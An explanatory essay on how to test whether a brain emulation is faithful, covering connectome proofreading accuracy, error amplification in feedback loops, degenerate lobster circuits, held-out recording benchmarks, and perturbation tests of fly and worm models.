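To make a connectome, researchers slice a brain, photograph the slices with an electron microscope and use software to trace each cell from slice to slice. The software sometimes splits one neuron into pieces or merges two neurons into one, and people have to correct these errors. The software can also miss synapses or mark ones that aren't there.

Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, report how accurately their software detected synapses in a female fruit fly. Of the synapses it marked, 87% were real, and it found 78% of the real ones. They could identify the cells on both sides for only 18% of the synapses. *Specific inhibition and disinhibition in the higher-order structure of a cortical connectome* reports better figures for a volume of mouse cortex. There, 96% of the marked synapses were real,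 and the software found 89% of the real ones and assigned 98% to the right partners.

No large connectome is complete, if that means every synapse joins two fully checked cells. *Connectome quality converges predictably to reveal optimal stopping points during proofreading* (Martinez, Matelsky and colleagues, 2026) puts FlyWire at 44.7% and the hemibrain, an earlier map of part of a fly's brain, at 36%. These figures understate how useful the maps are for many purposes, because analysis suggested that more checking would add synapses to known pathways rather than reveal new ones. Martinez and colleagues therefore track 15 overall properties of the network during correction, and suggest stopping when those properties settle. By that measure the hemibrain is over 95% complete. They warn that this measure can't establish whether a map is good enough for a specific question. The connections that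 make one person's judgement differ from another's could still be wrong after the overall properties have settled.

Checking the wiring by hand is slow. In one mouse project, a proofreader took an average of 43 minutes, including training time, to separate two wrongly merged cells. The automated method described in *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* kept 99% of the true synapses on dendrites, the branches that receive signals, but only about 60% of those on axons, the fibres that send them. Newer software does better. *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on more than 716,000 decisions by expert proofreaders, which reached human-level accuracy on tissue from mice, humans, zebrafish and flies.

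Some of the remaining errors are biased in one direction. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* explains that fly connectomes usually undercount a neuron's inputs, because software and proofreaders often can't join the finest dendrite fragments to their cells. In one region involved in learning, only 52.5% of the input synapses belong to an identified neuron, so the researchers multiplied the region's input counts by 1.9 to estimate the true ones. In mouse cortex, software is less accurate on inhibitory synapses, which quieten the receiving cell, than on excitatory ones. If the software misses more of the inhibitory synapses, a model built from its map will be too excitable everywhere.

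### From accurate parts to a faithful whole

In *Faithful simulation*, an article on the website Arbital, Yudkowsky imagines telling a powerful AI to scan a human brain and simulate it faster than real time. The AI has to verify its method, but testing it on whole simulated brains might create millions of people and kill them seconds later. Yudkowsky would prefer to test neurons and synapses, extending to perhaps two interacting *cortical columns*, small vertical blocks of the brain's outer layer. If the simulated pieces are indistinguishable from real ones, and a brain consists of such pieces joined together, the simulated brain should be faithful too.

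This inference requires small errors to stay small when the pieces are combined. Yudkowsky himself doubts that they always will. An error in one synapse may be smaller than the random jostling of its molecules and still matter if every synapse has the same error. For instance, if each synapse released slightly too much serotonin, the simulated person might become a psychopath.

A simple feedback loop shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a group of neurons excites itself, so that each unit of activity produces another 0.9 units on the next pass. This number is the loop's *gain*, g. An input of 1 produces a total of

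1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 1/(1 − g) = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10

If the model's gain is 5% too high, at 0.945, the total becomes 1/(1 − 0.945), or about 18. A test that allows a 5% error in the connections therefore allows an 82% error in the output. To keep the output within 5% of the truth, the gain would have to be accurate to about half a percent. If the gain were 12% too high, it would exceed 1 and the activity would grow without limit.

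The effect on the output depends heavily on whether the errors are independent. Suppose the loop consists of 10,000 equally strong connections, each typically wrong by 5%. If some are too strong and others too weak at random, the errors mostly cancel, and the gain is typically off by 5%/√10,000, or 0.05%. The output is then about 10.05. If all 10,000 are too strong by 5%, nothing cancels and the output is 18. A tester who examines the connections one at a time, and passes any that is within 5%, can't tell these cases apart. Averaging the errors, with their signs, would reveal the difference, but only for quantities that someone has thought to measure. With 400 connections, random errors of 5% average out to about 0.25%, small enough to expose a shared error of 0.5%.

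Feedback can also reduce errors. In a loop that inhibits itself with the same strength, the gain is −0.9 and the output is 1/(1 + 0.9), or 0.526. A 5% error in the gain changes the output to 0.514, a difference of about 2%. Since brains contain much inhibition, the compositional argument may hold for many circuits but fail for those that excite themselves.

Schuecker and colleagues found that their model of the visual areas of macaque cortex was highly sensitive to small changes. Some layers were too quiet, so they increased the external drive to the excitatory neurons there. An increase of a few percent pushed the network into a state with unrealistically high firing rates, and their theory put the threshold at about 0.77%. They could stabilise the model with small changes to its connections that stayed within the uncertainty of the anatomical data, so those data alone couldn't determine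 whether the network would be stable. Living cortex may be more robust than the model, but checking each part of the model to within 5% would not have revealed the instability.

The discussion page of Yudkowsky's article includes other objections. Tests on columns could miss slight differences that add up to, say, an 80% chance of schizophrenia, because nobody would compare thousands of simulated people with thousands of real brains. A rule that permits any difference the tester doesn't know about could also encourage the tester not to look. One participant suggested having an equally capable program try to tell the copy from the original. That program might always succeed, especially if the copy was simplified enough to run quickly, so good and bad copies would both fail. Or it might miss a serious flaw, as even a clever reader can miss a well-hidden message. The discussion also includes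 the more hopeful view that if a reasonably intelligent tester finds no differences between the columns, the simulated human may very well be faithful. The feedback example suggests that this depends on whether the tester looks for small shared errors as well as large individual ones.

### Different parts, same rhythm

A model can also match a system's overall behaviour even if its parts are wrong, because different internal parameters can produce the same activity or behaviour. Neuroscientists call this *degeneracy*. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied it in a small group of nerve cells that produces the *pyloric rhythm* in a lobster's stomach. In this rhythm, three types of neuron fire bursts in turn, repeating about every second and a half.

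They simplified the circuit to three model neurons and seven synapses. They chose five versions each of two neurons and six of the third, all of which behaved realistically in isolation. They gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, ranging from zero to strong enough to dominate the receiving cell. Then they simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

About 20% of the circuits produced bursts in the right order. The researchers then applied a stricter test based on recordings from 99 lobsters. A circuit passed if 15 features of its rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts, all fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. Of all the circuits, 452,516 (2.2%) passed. They included all 150 combinations of neurons and the full range of strengths for six of the seven synapses, while the seventh was nearly always weak. Even among circuits whose features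 all lay within 10% of those of a chosen example, most synapses varied in strength over the whole range.

A correct rhythm is therefore weak evidence that a model has the right synapses. Circuits with identical synaptic strengths also produced very different rhythms when their neurons differed, so even a perfect map of connections and their strengths would not determine the behaviour. Prinz and colleagues conclude that individual parts don't need precise values as long as the combination is well balanced. So a copy of a particular brain that combines values from different people could lose the balance that each person's brain had.

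In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether a database of models can adequately show how real circuits are built. Such a database does show which circuits could work, whether or not lobsters use them all. Prinz and colleagues cite laboratory measurements in which the density of a given channel type in the same identifiable neuron varied severalfold between animals. Real circuits therefore vary too, though perhaps less freely than the simulated ones.

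*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic* later compared 100 models of this circuit that had different parameters but similar outputs. Changes to the synapses disrupted the models less than changes to the neurons' own channels, which suggests that errors in the channels would do more harm. This is a problem for anyone working from a brain scan, because electron microscopy shows synapses well but channels hardly at all. Recordings of activity can rule out some combinations of parameters, and *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* notes that disturbing two seemingly identical circuits can reveal how they differ.

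### Which details matter

Specialists disagree about how much biology a faithful emulation has to include. Zanichelli and colleagues list candidates beyond neurons and synapses: glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), neuromodulators, hormones, ion concentrations, gap junctions (direct electrical connections between cells), plasticity rules and the spread of signalling molecules through tissue. Some experts think a neuron-by-neuron reconstruction may be enough, while others expect that an emulation will have to include individual molecules and their shapes.

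The evidence so far is piecemeal. Gap junctions can matter, since pathways in the fly model of Minnick and colleagues failed partly because one electrical connection was missing. The learning rule in Izhikevich's network affects how many groups form, but the number hardly changed when Pauli and colleagues removed a small constant strengthening of every synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues regard which details a model needs as an empirical question. They propose answering it before anyone attempts to model a mammal, by collecting complete data on structure, activity and molecules from the same individual worms, fish and flies.

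The survey also scored existing models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions. The connectivity scale, for example, runs from random wiring, through simple and then complex statistical rules, to an accurate connectome. No model scored highly on all ten dimensions, and some features were absent from every model. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the same work, covers 12 landmark simulations and describes them as strong on connectivity but weak on behavioural validation.

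A model can score high, or meet the minimum for an emulation, and still be inaccurate. Pauli and colleagues compared two learning rules that would both count as plasticity, but one produced thousands of groups and the other at most 11. Adding detail to raise a model's score could even make its predictions worse if the detail brings parameters that nobody has measured.

### Duplicating a brain

*From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* argues that adding detail to a program can never turn it into a duplicate. A simulation shares only a mathematical structure with its target, while a duplicate must also have the same relevant measurable properties and work by the same relevant causal processes.

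The paper illustrates this with a model of a forest fire. Each square of a grid contains nothing, a tree or a burning tree, and fire spreads to neighbouring squares. A computer running the model is a simulation, because electric charges in its memory stand for trees. Students could act out the same model on a chessboard by lighting and removing candles according to the rules. The candles really burn, but the students spread the fire, rather than the heat. If the students instead set out matches so close together that each lights the next, they have a duplicate.

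Applying this to a published model of a million neurons gives six criteria for a duplicate brain:

1. It contains vast numbers of objects with the electrical properties of neurons and synapses.
2. The neuron-like objects produce spikes.
3. Their activity depends on the movement of ions.
4. Dopamine and enzymes regulate the synapse-like objects.
5. The synapse-like objects change over both short and long periods.
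6. The neuron-like and synapse-like objects are connected in the right way.

An ordinary computer fails the third criterion no matter how accurate its program is. The paper relaxes the requirements for duplicating only the brain's computations, since the same computation can run on different materials, but it still requires a physical quantity that varies in proportion to each variable in the model. Ordinary digital memory doesn't provide this, because it stores a synapse's strength as a string of ones and zeros. It might be provided by analog chips whose components change their conductivity as current flows through them.

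These criteria are stricter than Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of an emulation, which requires it to change state by the same rule as the brain but not through the same physical process. The difference matters most to philosophers who believe that consciousness depends on the brain's particular causal powers. It matters less to the stroke patient's doctors, who need to know what she would choose, because a program could predict that correctly without moving ions as neurons do.

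## Evidence from recorded brain activity

A brain model built from accurate parts can still be inaccurate as a whole, so researchers also test the assembled model on held-out recordings from a living animal. How much a good score means depends on which data they held back and how reliable the recordings were.

### Choosing what to hold back

Suppose a laboratory records 1,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex for an hour while the mouse watches nature films. The easiest test for a model to pass is to predict the last 10 minutes after being fitted to the first 50. The model has already been fitted to every neuron it must predict, and the films are of a familiar kind. Activity also tends to persist from one moment to the next, especially in calcium imaging, which tracks neurons by a glow that fades slowly after a cell fires. A program that predicts no change can therefore score quite well,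 so a model should be credited only for its improvement over that score.

Predicting neurons that the modellers did not use in the fitting is harder. If they fit the model to 900 neurons and test it on another 100, the model must predict the activity of those 100 from their wiring, their type or the activity of the 900. The test is too easy if the missing cells' activity closely follows that of their neighbours, so it is better to leave out a whole group of similar cells.

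Predicting responses to a kind of stimulus the model was not fitted to is usually a harder test still. In nature films, tree trunks are vertical and the sky is bright and near the top. A model can use such regularities to predict activity in both later minutes and held-out neurons without learning what the neurons respond to. Those shortcuts fail if the laboratory shows the mouse moving dots. Of the three tests, only this one takes the model outside the conditions it was fitted to, where a simulated mind would have to work.

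### Correcting for unreliable recordings

A neuron responds a little differently each time an animal sees the same film, so even a perfect model can't match a recording perfectly. Researchers therefore show the film several times, estimate the highest correlation that a perfect model could reach, and divide the model's correlation by that ceiling. A common version of the formula is:

CC_norm = CC_abs / CC_max

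CC_max = √[(N · Var(ȳ) − V) / ((N − 1) · Var(ȳ))]

CC_abs is the correlation between the model's prediction and the neuron's average response over N showings. Var(ȳ) is the variance of that average response over the course of the film. V is the variance of the response in a single showing, averaged over the showings.

For example, a neuron's response has a variance of 5 in a typical single showing. Averaging over ten showings cancels most of the random variation, and the variance of the average is 1.4. The ceiling is then

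CC_max = √[(10 × 1.4 − 5) / (9 × 1.4)] = √(9/12.6) = 0.845

If the model's raw correlation is 0.55, its corrected score is 0.55/0.845, or 0.65. The share of variance a correlation accounts for is its square, so the model accounts for about 42% of the variation that repeats from one showing to the next, not 65%.

The correction adjusts for a neuron's unreliability, as self-agreement does for a person's answers, but it can mislead when the neuron is very unreliable. If the true ceiling is 0.3 and the researchers estimate it at 0.2, dividing a raw correlation of 0.15 by the estimate gives 0.75 instead of 0.5. The correction also treats all activity that doesn't repeat as noise. Some of it is noise, but some may come from the animal's attention, mood or thoughts. A simulated mind should reproduce these, even though someone modeling only vision can ignore them.

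### A fly model built without recordings

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) fitted a model without using recordings from any fly neuron. Their network has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections, covering 64 cell types in the part of a fruit fly's visual system that detects motion. The connectome supplied the connections and the number of synapses in each, but it could not supply each neuron's reaction speed, its resting voltage or the strength of a single synapse. The team assumed that cells of the same type share these values, which reduced the unknowns to 734, and set the values by training the network to estimate motion in videos.

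The team trained 50 versions and compared the ten that did best on the motion task with the findings of 26 earlier studies. Some of the fly's visual neurons respond to brightening and others to dimming, and experiments have established the preference of 32 cell types. The median prediction was right for all 32, and the version that did best on the motion task was right for 30.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because versions with the real wiring but random values for the unknowns also predicted these preferences accurately. The preferences follow largely from which synapses excite and which inhibit. The random versions did poorly on direction of motion, which was a more demanding test. The trained versions correctly predicted that cells called T4 respond to moving bright edges and cells called T5 to moving dark ones, and that the cells that send them input have no preferred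 direction.

The 50 versions disagreed about one subtype, T4c, which in real flies responds to upward motion. They fell into three groups:

| T4c's response in the model | Average error on the motion task |
|---|---|
| Prefers upward motion (correct) | 5.297 |
| Prefers downward motion | 5.316 |
| Has no preferred direction | 5.357 |

The versions that preferred downward motion did the task only 0.4% worse than the correct ones, even though one of their main motion detectors worked in reverse. In these versions, two of the cell types that feed T4 had swapped their preferences for brightening and dimming. Versions that performed better did tend to respond more realistically to direction, with a correlation of 0.60. But two models with identical wiring and nearly identical performance can still differ completely in what a particular cell does.

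The model also leaves out electrical synapses and neuromodulation, and the team trained it on only one of a fly's many visual tasks.

### Predicting a mouse's responses to new stimuli

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, relied on recordings instead of wiring. They recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice watching videos. A *foundation model* is a large network trained on broad data and then adapted to particular cases. The team trained the shared core of the network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice. They then froze the core and, for each new mouse, fitted only the parts that represent its view of the screen, its state of arousal and its individual neurons.

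The researchers tested the adapted models on four new mice, using unfamiliar natural videos and five kinds of stimulus absent from the training data: still images, drifting stripes, flashing dots, moving noise patterns and clouds of moving dots. On natural videos, the adapted models reached a median corrected correlation of 0.65 with less than 30 minutes of data from the new mouse, while models trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour. On drifting stripes, the adapted models passed 0.55 after 16 minutes of natural video, and the models trained from scratch again needed more than an hour to reach that level.

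By the calculation above, 0.65 corresponds to about 42% of the repeatable variation in a typical neuron and 0.55 to about 30%. These are strong results for models of visual cortex. The same kind of network beat the previous best model by 25–46% when trained and tested on the recordings from that model's study. Still, more than half of the repeatable variation in a typical neuron remained unexplained, even though scientists understand visual cortex comparatively well.

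The model did better on the simple properties that textbooks use to describe visual neurons. Many of these cells respond most to edges at one angle. For the 11% of neurons with the strongest preference, the angle in the model typically differed from the angle in the mouse by 4 degrees. With less selective cells included, 43% of the total, the typical difference was 7 degrees. So a model can get a neuron's main preference nearly right while missing much of its moment-to-moment activity.

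The shared core improved the predictions because the visual cortices of different mice have a lot in common. This helps a laboratory with little recording time, but it weakens the score as evidence about an individual. A model of the stroke patient that drew mostly on other people's brains might predict her responses to a film well and still miss whatever makes her judgement differ from theirs. Wang and colleagues also note that their model covers only parts of the visual system, in mice that were watching passively, with no decisions to make.

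### Forecasting the activity of a whole brain

A zebrafish larva is small and transparent enough for researchers to record most of its brain at once. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) is a public test of how well models can forecast the activity of a vertebrate brain. It uses recordings of more than 70,000 neurons in one larva, made over about two hours while the larva saw a series of visual displays. Each model receives a stretch of past activity and predicts roughly the next half-minute for each neuron. The test includes one type of display that is absent from the training data.

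The first models did better than simple baselines but left plenty of room for improvement, though it is hard to tell how much. Experimenters can replay a film to measure the brain's average response, but they can't return the fish's brain to an earlier state and let it run again, so nobody can directly measure the best accuracy a forecast could reach. If the fish's brain is chaotic, even a perfect model's forecasts would diverge from its activity within some unknown time.

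The test also uses a single fish, so a high score wouldn't show that the method works on another fish. It is promising mainly because researchers are mapping the synapses of that same fish. Zanichelli and colleagues describe data on structure and activity from the same individual as exceptionally rare. Once the map is finished, modellers can test whether knowing the wiring improves the forecasts.

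### How many neurons need recording

*Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) studies what a connectome and a few recordings can establish together. It uses two artificial networks, a teacher that stands for the brain and a student that has exactly the same wiring. The student starts without the teacher's settings for individual neurons, such as how strongly each responds to its input. The researchers train the student and then compare its activity with the teacher's, neuron by neuron. They can do this for every neuron because they built the teacher and know its true activity.

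Students trained only to perform the teacher's task often succeeded with internal activity that differed from the teacher's. For example, suppose two neurons feed an output cell equally and the task requires a total of 10. The first could contribute 9 and the second 1, or the other way round, because the wiring and the task fix only the sum. Recording one neuron is enough to work out the activity of the other.

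In the larger networks too, when the students also had to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, the activity of the unrecorded neurons came to match the teacher's. The number of neurons that had to be recorded depended on how many independent patterns the activity contained, not on the size of the network. If the activity of 1,000 neurons is always some mixture of ten patterns, and the wiring determines how each neuron combines them, ten well-chosen neurons can in principle reveal the mixture and therefore the activity of the other 990. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory can also identify which neurons are most worth recording.

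In the fly model, for example, when Lappalainen and colleagues kept only the versions in which T4c preferred upward motion, the two cell types that feed it also had the right preferences, so one measurement corrected three cell types. In a separate simulation, they found that wiring constrains activity best when each neuron connects to few others. The correlation between predicted and true activity was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, but 0.38 when 80% did. Adding rough estimates of connection strength raised it above 0.9 at every density.

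These results are encouraging for brain emulation, since no one can record every neuron in a human brain. But they assume that the student has a correct map of the wiring and that its neurons obey the same kind of equation as the teacher's. Real connectomes contain errors, and real neurons are more complicated than anyone's equations. Ordinary life may also involve far more patterns than a laboratory task. Someone who chooses between two buttons for an hour may use only a few of the patterns her brain can produce, and recordings from that hour can't show whether a simulation would reproduce the others.

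### Good predictions from the wrong mechanism

Without a connectome, a model has more freedom to fit the recordings in the wrong way. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with another teacher and student in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*. They trained the student to reproduce the activity of only some of the teacher's neurons. In some teachers, signals passed along a chain of neurons and faded. Students could match the recorded neurons but still develop *attractors*, patterns of activity that a network settles into and sustains by itself, which the teacher didn't have.

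Two neurons are enough to show how this can happen. A hidden neuron h loses a tenth of its activity at each step, and a recorded neuron x copies whatever h was doing one step earlier:

h(t+1) = 0.9 · h(t), x(t+1) = h(t)

If h starts at 10, x goes through 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.29. A modeller who sees only x will find that a simpler rule fits perfectly:

x(t+1) = 0.9 · x(t)

According to this rule, x keeps itself going, when it has no influence on its own future. The rule will pass any test on held-out time, and it will also work if h starts at 20 or 50. Recording h as well may not help, because once the activity is under way, h always equals 0.9 times x, so both explanations still fit the data.

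A modeller can expose the mistake by silencing x for one step. In the real circuit, h is unaffected and x immediately returns to the level it would have had anyway, whereas in the model x stays at zero. A connectome would also expose the mistake, by showing that x receives a synapse from h and none from itself. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* also uses disturbances to test networks fitted to cortical recordings.

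Researchers can learn something without disturbing the brain if they compare how activity changes as well as which states it passes through. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical Neural Activities* (Bu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) made both comparisons between recordings from the motor cortex of monkeys and the activity of 100-unit networks trained to move a simulated arm with six muscles. Networks that had first learned to reach between arbitrary points matched the recordings more closely on both measures than networks trained directly on the experimental tasks.

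This held for two tasks in which the targets appeared one at a time. The result reversed in a third task, where two targets appeared together and the arm had to reach for one and then the other. In that task, the networks with the broader training matched the monkeys less well. All three tasks involve the same arm and similar movements, so even a small change in what the brain has to plan can take a model outside its domain of validation.

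### What human brain imaging can test

The Stanford project to build a digital twin of the human brain will collect about 140 hours of imaging per participant on average, compared with the hour or so that the mouse laboratories typically get from one session. According to Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), the project will have ten campaigns, each adding a new domain of mental function. In the first, participants will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. In November, the team was still waiting for an ethics board's approval to recruit them, according to Chan's *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (2026).

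The researchers will scan each participant with two instruments in turn. Functional MRI with a very strong magnet locates activity to about a millimetre but is slow to register changes. A wearable helmet that measures the brain's magnetic fields tracks activity to the millisecond but locates it poorly. Neither can pick out single neurons. If half the neurons in a cubic millimetre of cortex fire when a person favours a treatment and the other half fire when she opposes it, the blood flow may be the same in both cases.

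The Stanford team hopes to get round this limit. Its "super-resolution" hypothesis is that a model forced to match both instruments' recordings and the participants' behaviour will reveal activity in finer detail than either instrument can record, rivalling measurements from electrodes inside the brain. More constraints do rule out more models, but even in the two-neuron circuit above, perfect recordings of both neurons still allowed two mechanisms. The hypothesis therefore needs a direct test, such as predicting the activity of single neurons in patients who already have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, rather than just a closer match to further scans.

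The project plans to test its model on held-out conditions, on other laboratories' data and against simpler baselines. These tests could show how well the model predicts a brain region's response to a new scene or task. With 140 hours of data per person, the team could also check whether a model adapted to one participant predicts that participant's scans better than other people's. If it does, that would be early evidence, though only at millimetre scale, of the individuality that Sandberg and Bostrom require at level 5 of their roadmap.

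Neuroscientists disagree about how useful such predictions are. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams, including ones at Meta, Neuralink and Stanford, are betting tens of millions of dollars that brain models will keep improving as they train on more data. It describes a published debate between the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault about whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain it, and whether explaining it requires modelling the body too. The Brown University researcher Pavlick objects in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026) that "you can't explain one black box with another black box".

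In *Toward a foundational brain model of intelligence*, Xiao-Jing Wang (2026) proposes building the connectome and the different cell types into such models, so that each area of the model corresponds to a known area of the brain. Without this, researchers have to match each brain area to the part of the network that best fits its scans. In one study of vision, the order of the matched parts correlated with the anatomical order of the areas at only about 0.6.

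If a black box had correctly predicted thousands of similar choices, doctors could reasonably use its prediction about the patient without an explanation of her brain. The mechanism matters when the new case differs from those tested, because doctors can't tell where a model that works for the wrong reason will fail.

### From activity to judgements

Only a few of these experiments involve anything like a judgement. Wang describes one in which monkeys reported whether they had seen a very faint image. Activity in the primary visual cortex followed what was on the screen, while activity in part of the prefrontal cortex followed what the monkey reported, even when the report was wrong. A model based on the macaque connectome reproduced both patterns and the monkeys' success rate at each contrast level.

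The model also made a prediction about the trials on which monkeys reported an image that wasn't there. When experimenters average these trials, prefrontal activity appears to climb gradually. In the model, the activity jumps suddenly at a different time on each trial, so the average rises gradually. A rival model in which activity climbs gradually on each trial could match the average equally well. Scores based on averages over trials can't distinguish the two models, so researchers who want to know how a brain reaches a decision have to compare single trials.

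A model can have an excellent activity score and still get a close decision wrong. If two groups of neurons compete to determine an answer, with "yes" firing at 50.5 spikes a second and "no" at 49.5, a model that puts them at 49.9 and 50.1 is off by about 1% in each group but gives the opposite answer. Another model might be off by 20% in thousands of neurons that don't affect the decision and still answer correctly. Activity scores usually weight all recorded neurons equally, but a decision may depend on a small difference between a few of them.

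The fly and mouse models also keep their connections fixed once training ends, and their tests don't require them to learn anything. A model could pass every test on an hour of recordings without a functioning memory system, if nothing in that hour required one. But the stroke patient's view of feeding tubes may depend on having watched her mother die in hospital, and on how that memory has changed over twenty years.

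Timing is also a problem in her case. Few people have their brain activity recorded in detail while they are healthy, so the doctors would probably have only scans taken after the stroke. A model that closely matched those scans would be a faithful copy of an injured brain, but the doctors want to consult the judgement she had before the stroke.

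## Evidence from disturbing the brain and from artificial brains with known answers

Silencing one neuron exposed the wrong rule in the two-neuron circuit, even though the rule had fitted every recording. In a *perturbation test* like this one, researchers make the same change to the model and to the original and compare the effects.

Such a test can be necessary even when the wiring is known, as a circuit of three neurons shows. Neuron A excites B and C, and B also excites C. A connectome would show all three connections but not exactly how strong they are. Suppose B fires at the same rate as A, while C gets a share u of its drive from A and the rest from B:

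B = A, C = u · A + (1 − u) · B

If A fires 10 times a second, B and C do too, whatever the value of u. One modeller sets u at 0.9 and another sets it at 0.1. Both models have the right wiring and match the recordings exactly, and they would still match if A sped up to 20. They come apart only when someone silences B:

| Neuron silenced | C's firing rate if u = 0.9 | C's firing rate if u = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
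| None | 10 | 10 |
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 1 |

The same experiment on the animal gives the true value of u, since C's rate after the silencing is 10u. Silencing A would not distinguish the models, because B would stop too, leaving C with no input in either model. Passing many tests is therefore weak evidence for a model if a wrong model would have passed them too.

### Switching a fly's neurons on and off

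Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, tested a model of 127,400 neurons in a fruit fly's brain. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, leaks charge between them and fires when its voltage reaches a threshold. All the neurons have the same settings. The strength of a connection is its number of synapses times a constant, and it is positive or negative depending on which chemical the sending neuron probably releases.

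That constant is the only setting the team tuned. They chose it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive a motor neuron called MN9 to about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the proboscis, the mouthpart that a fly extends to feed. Because this tuning set the strength of MN9's response to sugar, the evidence has to come from the model's other predictions. MN9's response still depends on the wiring, since it fired in every simulation with the real connection strengths but in only one of 100 when the team shuffled them at random.

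For the largest test, the team bred flies in which light switches on one type of neuron. They tested 106 cell types from the feeding region and watched whether the proboscis lifted. The experimenters didn't know which type the light switched on in each fly.

| | Proboscis lifted | Proboscis did not lift |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted lifting | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no lifting | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types (95%), but answering "no" every time would have been right about 92 (87%), because most types don't lift the proboscis. More impressively, the model found 10 of the 14 types that do, with only one false alarm. This result assumes that the simulated neurons fire 50 times a second. At 200 times a second, the model raised five more false alarms.

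Silencing a cell tests whether a behaviour needs it. The model predicted that six cell types were necessary for the fly's response to water, and five of them were. It predicted that five others were unnecessary, and four of them were. Earlier experiments had identified five cell types necessary for the response to sugar, and the model clearly picked out three of them.

Some of the successful predictions went against what researchers would otherwise have expected. Earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low concentrations of salt, but the model correctly predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding. It also correctly predicted that a strong sugar solution would overcome this suppression but not the effect of bitter-sensing neurons. Two groups of touch-sensing neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming,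 through 103 and 78 synapses. Based on those counts, researchers would expect both groups to activate it. The model predicted that only the first would do so strongly, and recordings from flies confirmed this.

The model's failures suggest what it is missing. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes a living fly extend its proboscis, but not in the model. Phantom inhibits a second cell type, which inhibits a third, which helps to drive MN9. Shiu and colleagues suspect that the second type is normally active in a living fly, so inhibiting it releases the third. In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting the second type changes nothing. Another cell type, Usnea, matters for feeding in the fly but not in the model. It seems to depend on neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that the model leaves out.

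The predictions hardly depended on the tuned constant. Raising it by 30% left 88% of all tested predictions correct, and lowering it by 30% left 85%. The predictions depended more on the team's assumption that glutamate, which can excite or inhibit a fly's neurons, always inhibits them. When the team assumed the opposite, the false-alarm rate in the activation test rose from 1% to 16%, and the bitter-sensing and Ir94e neurons no longer suppressed feeding.

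A newer model has passed a single test of this kind. *Searching for Links Between Brain and Behavior in the Fruit Fly* (John, 2026) describes a network that Gizem Özdil and colleagues built from the connectome and trained to reproduce grooming. The model predicted that ten types of neuron are important for coordinating the movements. The researchers tested one, an inhibitory type called c23, by activating it with light, and the flies stopped grooming almost immediately. That supports the prediction about c23 but leaves the other nine untested. The evidence would be stronger if activating inhibitory neurons outside those ten types had no effect on grooming.

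Flies are also a favourable case because their brains differ little from fly to fly and their wiring drives their behaviour, whereas learning shapes much of the function of mammalian cortex (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). A model with identical settings for every neuron can work for a reflex that all flies share, but the stroke patient's doctors want to know about a judgement that she may share with few other people.

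### Where the 91% figure comes from

Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, announced that his company's simulated fly, which joins Shiu and colleagues' brain model to a virtual body, had "91% behavior accuracy". The figure spread widely online in March 2026, but he gave no source for it. His company, Eon Systems, published a technical description two days after the announcement, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which doesn't mention the figure. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, complained in The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026) that the figure remained unexplained.

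The figure almost certainly comes from Shiu and colleagues, who report that 91% of 164 predictions agreed with experiments. The predictions concern, for example, whether a given cell responds to a taste, or whether switching it on or off changes a reflex. They come from a brain model without a body, so the figure does not measure how closely the simulated fly behaves like a living one.

Of the 164 predictions, 106 come from the activation test, in which "no" was usually the right answer. Shiu and colleagues report 84% accuracy on the other 58, or about 49 correct. A Human Progress article gives the model's accuracy as 95%, which matches the result of the activation test alone, 101 correct out of 106.

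### An atlas of signals in the worm

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested the wiring of a worm's whole head instead of one or two circuits. Every 30 seconds, they used light to activate one neuron while recording the others. Across 113 worms, they collected data on 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, activating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second. The criteria were strict, so the experiment left undecided whether many of the other pairs are connected.

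The researchers then ran the same experiment on a model. They took its connections from the worm's connectome, used gene activity to estimate which ones excite and which inhibit, and traced signals along every path. Pairs for which the model predicted a large response tended to respond more strongly. But across all pairs, the model's R² for response size was below zero, which means its predictions were less accurate than predicting the average response every time.

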